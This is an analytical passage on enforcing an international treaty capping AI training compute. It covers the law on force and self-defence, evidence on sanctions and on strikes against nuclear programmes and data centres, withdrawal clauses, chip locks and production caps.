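Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against other states. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. This is a problem for both MAIM and Article XII, because they rely on threats.

The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

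States and lawyers have long disputed how early self-defence may begin. Some read Article 51 as requiring an attack that has already started, while many others accept action against an imminent one. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued afterwards that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In 2002 the United States claimed a wider right, covering threats whose time and place were still uncertain, but few governments agreed. A UN panel accepted action against imminent attacks in 2004 but said states should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

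Training a model fits even the wider version poorly. The government may intend no attack, and the danger may be years away. The third country would need five years to match one of today's largest training runs, which leaves ample time to approach the Security Council. Supporters of Article XII can answer that nobody could respond after a superintelligence had escaped control, so the last chance to act might come long before any harm. Some lawyers judge imminence by the last opportunity for effective defence, but they still mean defence against an armed attack, which does not include a laboratory accident.

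The coalition could also consider countermeasures, in which a state that has been wronged suspends some of its own obligations to press the wrongdoer to stop. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they require a breach of international law. A non-party that exceeds the cap has not broken the agreement. The coalition could argue that the country had violated its general duty not to let its territory be used to harm others, but it would first have to persuade other states that the training run posed a serious risk.

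| Measure | Likely legal position against a non-party |
|---|---|
| Visa bans, ending aid | Generally lawful, even if the target has done nothing illegal |
| Trade sanctions | Lawful if they fit an exception in trade law |
| Freezing a company's assets | Often lawful under national law, but investment treaties may apply |
| Freezing a central bank's assets | Disputed, because states have immunity |
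| Cyber operation that destroys equipment | Probably a use of force |
| Seizing chips abroad or bombing a site | Unlawful without Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence |

The entry on cyber operations reflects the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to such operations. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack.

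### Why members' consent does not bind the target

Under Article XII, members agree that each other's measured protective actions are not aggression, and they agree not to regard them as provocative or retaliate against them. This could stop one member from imposing sanctions on another after a strike.

The agreement cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined it. If members unlawfully struck a cluster in such a country, it could defend itself and ask its allies to help. Members also cannot fully release each other from their duties under the UN Charter, because Article 103 makes those duties prevail over any other treaty. The African Union's founding treaty does let it intervene to stop genocide or war crimes, but only in member countries, which have consented to this.

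The Security Council is the exception, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. It ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction in 1991, and it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. A resolution could make a compute cap binding on every country in advance, much as Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The new resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. A coalition led by the United States and China should seek it when the agreement starts, before any particular country is the target and has allies on the Council to protect it.

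### How well sanctions work

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues' *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) is the standard study. It counts 204 cases since the First World War and finds that sanctions contributed to at least partial success in 34 percent of them. The rate depended heavily on the demand:

| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
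| Change of government or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |

Admitting inspectors to one building might count as a modest change. Giving up a national AI programme would be a major one.

Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, which had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted only five of the 40 and found that force had settled 18 of the others. Hufbauer and colleagues count cases where sanctions helped, while Pape counts only those where sanctions worked alone. The first count is more relevant to a drafter because the ladder in Article XII combines sanctions with a threat of force, but Pape's result is a reason not to expect much from sanctions alone.

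Both counts may understate the effect of threatening sanctions, because they may miss governments that give in early. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that threats which ended a dispute before sanctions began won larger concessions than sanctions in force. Nicholas Miller found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that, since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Most of the countries that went ahead anyway had little to lose from such sanctions.

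Sanctions also take time. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits only in a 2015 deal, after the United States and Europe had cut its oil sales and access to banks. It then gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. Iran began to exceed the limits after the United States left the deal in 2018.

### Strikes and sabotage against nuclear programmes

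In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq's leaders had not fully committed to building a bomb before the strike. Afterwards they started a uranium enrichment programme with more money and staff, and hid it from inspectors.

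Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, ten years after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Defenders of the strike credit it with the delay. But the war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's secret weapons programme, and without them Iraq might well have built a bomb. The defenders have a better example in Syria, where Israel bombed a site in 2007 that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

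Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed around 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The operation took years to prepare and delayed Iran's enrichment program by months at most. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) judged the setback modest and temporary. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) pointed out that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the year after the attack.

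The air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel began them on 13 June and the United States joined nine days later. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten weapons, according to *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* (Shafaq News, 2026).

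Iran had also declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable", PBS reported. A new war began that month and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

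The strikes therefore deprived Iran of its main plants, but outsiders no longer knew what was left. A coalition that bombed a cluster could face the same problem, because the owner might move some of the chips beforehand and would be unlikely to let inspectors in afterwards.

Iran makes its own centrifuges, but hardly any country outside the coalition could make advanced AI chips. If export bans held, a country that lost its chips could not easily replace them, so a strike might gain the coalition years. The bans would matter more than the strike, however, because a country that could still buy chips would soon have another cluster.

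### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. This was the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Data centres had been targets of cyberattacks before. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian centre with military links (Asia Times, 2026).

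*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks impaired two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon said it could not recover the data held only in one of the UAE groups, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies.

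An attack can stop a training run that is under way, but the owner of a finished model can keep backups in other buildings or countries. Force used to uphold a training limit would therefore achieve most before training ended, when the evidence about the model's abilities was weakest.

Even in a lawful war, each target must itself be lawful. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian. A cluster that trains a commercial model would probably fail this test, however dangerous the model might become. The coalition would need good evidence that the country's armed forces were using the cluster or would use it.

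Many data centres serve both civilian and military customers. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still weigh the harm to the civilian part. In the UAE, the attacks cut people off from banking and food-delivery apps. Under the MIRI draft, members would limit such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is weaker than the existing duty to take all feasible precautions. A drafter should use the wording of the existing law.

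### Two countries on the ladder

Suppose the coalition uses satellite images and sales records to find a cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents in a small state that exports $20 billion of goods a year to coalition members. A second state outside the agreement has nuclear weapons and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The coalition applies the same measures to both states, and both train continuously from the day the coalition finds their clusters. The percentages show how much of an 8 × 10^27 FLOP training run, the size of today's largest, each state could complete in that time.

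| Time | New step | 20,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Request for information, offer of a visit, visa bans | 0.7% | 16% |
| 3 months | Freeze on the operator's assets | 2% | 49% |
| 6 months | Trade sanctions, appeal to the Security Council | 4% | 99% |
| 12 months | Decision on further measures | 8% | Finished |

The small state has strong reasons to settle. Renting out its chips at $2 an hour each would bring in at most $350 million a year, while losing a tenth of its exports to members would cost $2 billion. It also resembles the countries that gave way to threats in Miller's study. The cluster would need nearly 13 years to train a model that matches today's frontier, or a little over three if its owner waited for better training methods. Yet it would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours, and Article XII might then allow an attack. The agreement should therefore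 define an emergency by how soon a cluster could train a dangerous model, rather than how soon it could pass the cap.

The coalition could also buy the chips, which would cost about $620 million at the MIRI draft's price. The United States made a similar purchase in 1994, when it bought around 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it out of the country. Buying clusters might encourage others to build them for sale, so the coalition should pay less than the clusters cost to build. A purchase would still be cheaper than a long sanctions campaign, and it would leave no chips unaccounted for.

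Delay is more dangerous if the small state has the weights of a leading model to build on. Evidence that it has them would justify escalating faster, but would not by itself make an attack lawful.

Sanctions would probably come too late to stop the nuclear-armed country. Large economies can withstand heavy economic pressure. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine for years. North Korea, which is far poorer, has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of sanctions.

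The remaining option is force against a country that could answer with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a first strike in a nuclear standoff:

smallest gain that justifies a strike = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of disabling the other side's weapons, D is the damage if that fails, and I is the cost of trying. If D is 100 and I is 1, the gain must exceed 12 when π is 90 percent and 910 when it is 10 percent. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI lacks this deterrent because the loser could not strike back. An attack on a data centre would leave the holdout's missiles intact, so the attacker would be relying on the holdout not to use them.

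A nuclear-armed country whose clusters were attacked might show restraint, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025 when they exchanged air and missile strikes without using nuclear weapons. But a government whose most important technology was under attack might suspect that its missiles would be attacked next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments may accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining powerful AI. The country under attack might accept the same risk to keep its AI.

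How much risk of nuclear war a strike is worth depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of producing superintelligence, and a strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing that. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, the strike lowers the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points. If the chance is 95 percent, closer to MIRI's view, it lowers the risk by nearly 5 points. Someone who thought nuclear war as bad as extinction should oppose the strike if it raised the risk of war by more than it lowered the risk of extinction, while someone who thought war a tenth as bad could accept ten times as much risk. Governments would have to agree on these numbers within weeks, without data to settle them.

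Article XII therefore adds little against a nuclear-armed holdout that already has its chips. The coalition would do better to act while the cluster is under construction, by withholding chips and offering reciprocal inspections. It should also prioritize nuclear-armed countries with large clusters when it decides who must join before the cap takes effect.

### Retaliation, mistakes and pretexts

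If one member of an AI coalition orders a strike, retaliation may fall on countries that had no part in the decision, including other members. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at six Gulf states and hit homes, hotels and airports, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Members' own clusters would be obvious targets, since large data centres are hard to hide and, according to UNIDIR, extremely costly to defend against military attack. Any member that hosts the forces involved should have a say before a strike.

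Governments have also acted on bad evidence. In 1998 the United States launched missiles that destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, which it had linked to nerve gas on evidence that many experts later found weak. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Evidence about AI would be harder to judge, because a dangerous training run and a harmless one can use the same chips.

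Suppose that one in 20 large clusters in countries outside the agreement is training something dangerous, and that an intelligence source correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous clusters but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Then 68 percent of the flagged clusters would be harmless. If states attacked only clusters that were also flagged by a second source, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, 19 percent of the attacks would still hit harmless sites. Supporters can reply that a wrongly destroyed data centre is a small loss compared with human extinction, but that argument would justify an attack on almost any evidence, and it leaves out the people killed and the risk of war.

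A government might also use the agreement as a pretext to damage a competitor's AI industry. Scher and colleagues respond that public statements and a review make abuse easier to identify. They also argue, correctly, that some states would act with or without a treaty. But the promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions discourages other members from punishing an abuse while they argue about whether it was measured.

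The threat of attack also affects where and how holdouts build their clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians, but a country that fears an attack may put its cluster in a city or underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE began to consider underground data centres after the Iranian strikes. The small state could also divide its 20,000 chips among 20 sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably. Defenders of Article XII can point out that dispersal makes training slower and more expensive, and that more sites mean more potential informants. Even so, early threats of force could make the coalition's monitoring less effective.

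### A narrower clause

A drafter could keep the sanctions in Article XII and tie the use of force to existing law:

> A Party may use force, or cyber operations that destroy equipment, against a non-Party only if the UN Security Council has authorised this or the UN Charter permits it as self-defence. Before acting, the Party shall submit its evidence to a panel of five experts, none of whom may be nationals of that Party. The panel shall give its opinion within 72 hours. The Party shall also obtain the consent of any other Party whose territory it intends to use. The panel shall review the action within 30 days, hear the State affected and publish its findings.

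The panel replaces the Executive Council as reviewer. Barring the acting member from voting would not work while the Council has only two members, the United States and China, because each would be the sole judge of the other's strikes. The panel's opinion would not be binding, but a government that attacked after an unfavourable one would find it harder to keep its allies' support.

Scher and colleagues would probably object that the narrower wording weakens deterrence, since a holdout could count on a veto in the Security Council. But the loss may be small, because they concede that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its security, and a great power that truly expected extinction would act regardless of the clause. The narrower wording mainly restrains less certain governments, which are the most likely to attack by mistake or for other reasons.

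## Withdrawal by a party

The countries most likely to join an agreement hold the largest stocks of AI chips, so a member that leaves could be more dangerous than any country that never joined. If the United States, China and their close allies were members, the largest holder outside the agreement would be Malaysia, with perhaps 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The table shows the effect of one member leaving if it kept all its chips and pooled them for training.

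| Member that leaves | H100-equivalents it takes | Total outside afterwards | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 million | 32 million | 10 hours | 3 days |
| China | 4 million | 6.8 million | 3 days | 23 days |
| All of Europe | 2 million | 4.8 million | 6 days | 46 days |

A party that withdraws also keeps its developers and finished models, and it knows how the inspectors work. Export bans would hurt it only slowly.

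### What the texts require

| Agreement | Notice | Must the leaver state its reasons? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti-Wasil draft | 6 months | Yes | None |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | No | Leaver gives up or disables its clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Yes | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Yes | Duties under other international law continue |
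| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | No | None |
| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | 12 months | Yes | A country at war stays bound until the war ends |

Both AI drafts borrow their withdrawal test from the nuclear treaties, under which a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because each member judges this for itself, the test doesn't prevent any member from leaving, but requiring a member to state its reasons at least lets the others know what they might offer to change its mind. The MIRI draft ought to require such a statement too.

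The MIRI draft is much stricter about hardware. During the 12 months, the withdrawing country must help the technical body certify that it will be unable to train or run systems above the limits. It must, under supervision, either send all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. A covered cluster is anything above 16 H100-equivalents, so the country would keep almost no AI hardware. It would apparently also lose the use of existing models above the cap, which members may keep running. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

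At the draft's price of about $31,000 per H100, China would have to give up chips worth about $125 billion and the United States chips worth $900 billion. The draft offers no compensation. Its procedure is also flawed, because a departing founder would still sit on the Council during the notice period, so China could veto every proposed destination for its own chips.

One of the draft's authors, replying to a reader, expressed little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, because the team has no special expertise in them and negotiators would rework them anyway. The author mainly argued that leaving would be unattractive, since a country outside the agreement would either get no chips or risk having its AI projects disrupted. This describes the UAE's choice well but not that of the United States, which designs and owns most of the world's AI chips.

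### How little a notice period protects

If a member with one million H100-equivalents gave notice of withdrawal and turned inspectors away the same day, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days by the usual formula. It could finish nearly two training runs the size of today's largest within the Miotti-Wasil draft's six-month notice period, and nearly four within the MIRI draft's twelve-month period.

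The 12 days assume that every chip works on one job at half its peak speed. Less favourable assumptions lengthen the run considerably:

| Assumption | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| All chips, half of peak speed | 12 days |
| All chips, a fifth of peak speed | 29 days |
| A quarter of the chips, half of peak speed | 46 days |
| A quarter of the chips, a fifth of peak speed | 4 months |
| The same, after three months of preparation | 7 months |

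The lower speed is plausible if the chips sit in many data centres with slow links between them. Most of the chips may also be in use by hospitals and businesses that the government does not want to cut off. Preparation could take longer than three months if the agreement's research ban has broken up the best teams.

A withdrawing country chooses the date, and it can gather data, rehearse on small models and bring its researchers back before it tells anyone. It can also start from a model it already has. Even the slowest case in the table ends five months before the MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period does. The notice period therefore protects the other members only if inspectors stay in the data centers throughout, and a country that intends to race has a strong reason to remove them.

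### Why Finke wants a shorter notice period

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, so that a member can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that already has enough chips for a run at the limit but is only starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months, so a member that had to give a year's notice might be overtaken before it could leave. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

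The two proposals differ because Finke wants to let a worried member leave quickly, while the MIRI draft is designed to keep a dangerous one in. Four months would be enough for a departing member with a million chips to complete one of today's largest training runs, which would take three.

In Finke's proposal, the four months are part of a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, and if the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The end date makes it less urgent for any one member to leave, though companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend the last year preparing to race. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. If one did, however, Finke thinks a treaty that preserves too little sovereignty would make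 violations more likely. That warning reasonably applies to the surrender of hardware in the MIRI draft, because a government might cheat if leaving openly would cost it $900 billion.

Drafters could address Finke's concern without a short notice period. If an outsider comes close to the frontier, the members could jointly raise the cap for a fixed time, as the naval powers did with their gun limit in 1937. Members could then respond without leaving the agreement.

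### North Korea's exit

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty twice. IAEA inspectors began work there in 1992 and found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two further sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it first gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

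The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The United States and many others do not recognise it, so they regard North Korea's weapons as a violation. The Security Council discussed the matter in April 2003 and took no action. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The sanctions resolution, Resolution 1718, also demanded that the country return to the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the resolution as a precedent for acting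 against a state that has left a treaty, but concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 45 months after it announced for the second time that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council wasted most of that time, and an AI coalition would have only weeks. One lesson that is easy to apply is that the agreement should say that a withdrawal notice lapses when a country suspends it, and that any new notice restarts the full notice period.

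Governments and experts later proposed ways to reduce what a country gains by leaving. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer left its inspection agreement. It also urged them to require that inspections of the exported items continue after an exit. Both conditions apply only if the exporter writes them into its contracts. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's inspections, wanted a standing Security Council resolution that would apply automatically to any country that broke its safeguards and then withdrew. The Council has not adopted such a resolution.

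Iran may soon withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament said in November that several such bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leaders.

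Both of the 2009 conditions would suit an AI agreement, because servers are easier to ship back than reactors and every authorised chip sale could include the conditions from the start. They would cover the UAE's imports well, but not Huawei's chips in China or American companies' chips in Virginia.

### The law on leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may withdraw from a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Omitting the exit clause, an option Finke considers, would not entirely prevent withdrawal. Article 56 prohibits withdrawal from a treaty that has no provision for it, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In those cases, the departing country must give 12 months' notice.

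Article 62 allows a party to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. That argument looks weak for any agreement with provisions on non-parties, since those provisions show that the drafters foresaw that possibility.

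A member that follows the exit clause breaks no rule, so the others have no breach to answer. A member that expels inspectors during its notice period is in a different position, because it is still bound. Article 60 calls the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose a material breach, and it gives the others three remedies:

- Acting unanimously, they may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
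- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

The last remedy suits arms control, where one country's cheating endangers all the others. If China began a large run during its notice period, the United States could stop observing the cap without anyone's permission. Article 65 normally requires three months' warning before a country does this, except in cases of special urgency. (The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.) An AI agreement should set its own, much shorter warning period.

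Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a country's future obligations but not those the treaty has already created, so the country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. A duty to surrender chips during the notice period would probably survive in the same way. A duty to accept inspectors after withdrawal survives only if the treaty provides for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, withdrawal does not affect a country's duties under other international law, particularly the 1925 ban on using poison gas. No comparable older rule limits AI training.

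Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a country that has withdrawn remains subject to protective action. However, its earlier signature would probably not make an attack lawful, because a state can normally withdraw its consent to the use of force on its territory.

### Shut-off switches and expiring licences

Scher and colleagues list three stronger measures for parties worried about withdrawal, though they leave them out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches inside covered clusters that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could have hardware locks that need regular approval from several parties. Or countries could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it.

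None of the hardware is ready. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch. Scher and Thiergart warn that verification mechanisms take substantial time to test and install, which governments may not have if they start only after a catastrophe.

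The switch works only if a signal reaches the cluster, and a withdrawing party could block that signal by cutting the cable or shielding the building. Blocking communication would not stop a licence from expiring, so the party would have to forge an approval or break the lock on each chip to keep using the chips.

The length of the licence determines how much computation a party can do after it withdraws. A party with one million chips that renewed its licence just before withdrawing could perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a week or nearly 8 × 10^27 in 90 days. A 90-day licence would therefore allow a full training run at today's frontier. A weekly licence would be far safer, but if a dispute or software fault prevented a renewal, hospitals and banks would lose their AI services within days.

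The number of key holders who must approve a licence also matters. If all of them must approve, any one can shut down everyone else's clusters. If three out of five are enough, a country that withdraws cannot renew its own licences alone, and a single hostile rival cannot cancel them. China would then be concerned about how many of the five were American allies.

Locks would also spread slowly, because they work only in new chips. If members replaced a quarter of their original stock each year, half of that stock would still have no locks after two years.

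### Data centres as hostages

The fullest version of these ideas is Plan A, a recommended course for AI policy published this year by the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explains how the deal would be enforced in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone bypassed the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in, for example, Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's buildings, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first.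 The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to return both countries to roughly where they stood before the deal, with less risk of a world war than aiming missiles at data centres in Virginia.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that this part would work. Detection might take days, and by then the withdrawing party could have copied its new model elsewhere. Destroying the clusters might also take days, during which the party could disable the locks or fly in troops to defend the buildings.

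Forethought worries most about whether any country would actually destroy a rival's data centres. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but a country whose rival breaks the deal can either destroy the rival's data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. China would have a particular reason to hesitate. In Plan A, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but it would fall back to a tenth as much if the two countries destroyed all of each other's compute outside their protected reserves.

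Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be enormous but sees this as an advantage, because a government would then destroy data centres only to stop something worse, not over a tariff. This answers the worry that governments would do it for trivial reasons, but not Forethought's point that a government unsure how bad things are will wait. Forethought's remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. A false alarm would then lead to an act of war, and the proposal contradicts what the US government says the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

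The host countries are a further difficulty. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer in exchange for money and influence, and they probably would. Electricity is a harder problem. At the current rate, American buyers take about 24 million H100-equivalents a year, which would need more than 20 gigawatts, while Mongolia's entire power system has less than 3. A host that seized a million chips would also immediately become a holdout. Any host should therefore be a member of the agreement, with inspectors on site and no developers able to use seized chips.

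### Production caps

Limits on making new chips are less dramatic and probably more useful. Without them, a party's stock of chips can keep growing while it complies, which makes a later withdrawal more dangerous. If China's stock of 4 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 25 million in two years, and China could complete one of today's largest training runs in under four days instead of 23.

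*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same effect between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause, but the follower may secretly resume. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. These times are much longer than 23 days because they include the research needed to catch up, not just the computation for one run.

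The shrinking window raises the price of deterrence. In the model, inspectors detect a secret project at random, at an average rate that depends on how much the two countries spend. The rate needed to make cheating unprofitable is

findings per month = temptation to cheat / months available to respond

With Gan's payoffs, the temptation is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month. Each country gains enough from the pause to justify up to 0.056 findings a month. The required rate exceeds that limit once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of pausing. From then on, monitoring the agreement costs its members more than they gain from it. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to month 31.8.

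Gan presents these inputs as illustrations, not estimates. Compute doubles every six months in the model, faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, so events would probably unfold more slowly in reality. The model also counts even a temporary lead as a decisive loss for the other side. In Gan's example, the original leader still reaches the final milestone first, even after letting the follower cheat for three years. The direction of the result is still convincing, and a production cap is the obvious way to slow compute growth.

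Plan A instead lets compute grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends growth in a coordinated world as long as countries prepare in advance for a breakdown, partly because larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones with cleverer designs. Compute in the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The downside, Forethought calculates, is that if each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research about five times faster, progress that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

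Forethought would start by freezing chip and factory construction, partly because members can lift a freeze later but are unlikely to demolish existing factories. The argument for a freeze is stronger for an agreement like MIRI's, which bans larger models anyway. Under such an agreement, extra chips would only serve more customers, but they could be used for training as soon as a member withdrew. However, a freeze would not reduce the lead that existing chips give a withdrawing member, and it would delay the arrival of chips with locks.

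### Whether Washington or Beijing would agree

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shut-off. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such feature. China would find a lock that US officials openly controlled much harder to accept than a suspected one. The United States has spent years removing Huawei equipment from its telephone networks for fear of Chinese interference, and seems no more likely to accept AI chips that need codes from the Chinese government to run.

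Kokotajlo guesses that China's leaders do not yet take the loss of control over AI very seriously and expect their position to improve with time. He thinks the United States may be more reluctant than China because it is ahead. Either country could change its mind after a frightening incident. His group has run about a hundred war games, and in a fair number the two countries agreed to unplug their data centres, though often too late.

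Production caps have the best chance of the four measures, since neither country would give its rival a switch. But a freeze at today's level would fix the American advantage at about seven to one. China would want room to grow, perhaps through a higher quota until it reached an agreed fraction of the American stock. Each extra chip would shorten China's breakout time. Switches and foreign data centres are realistic only for governments that already fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

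### What the remaining members can do

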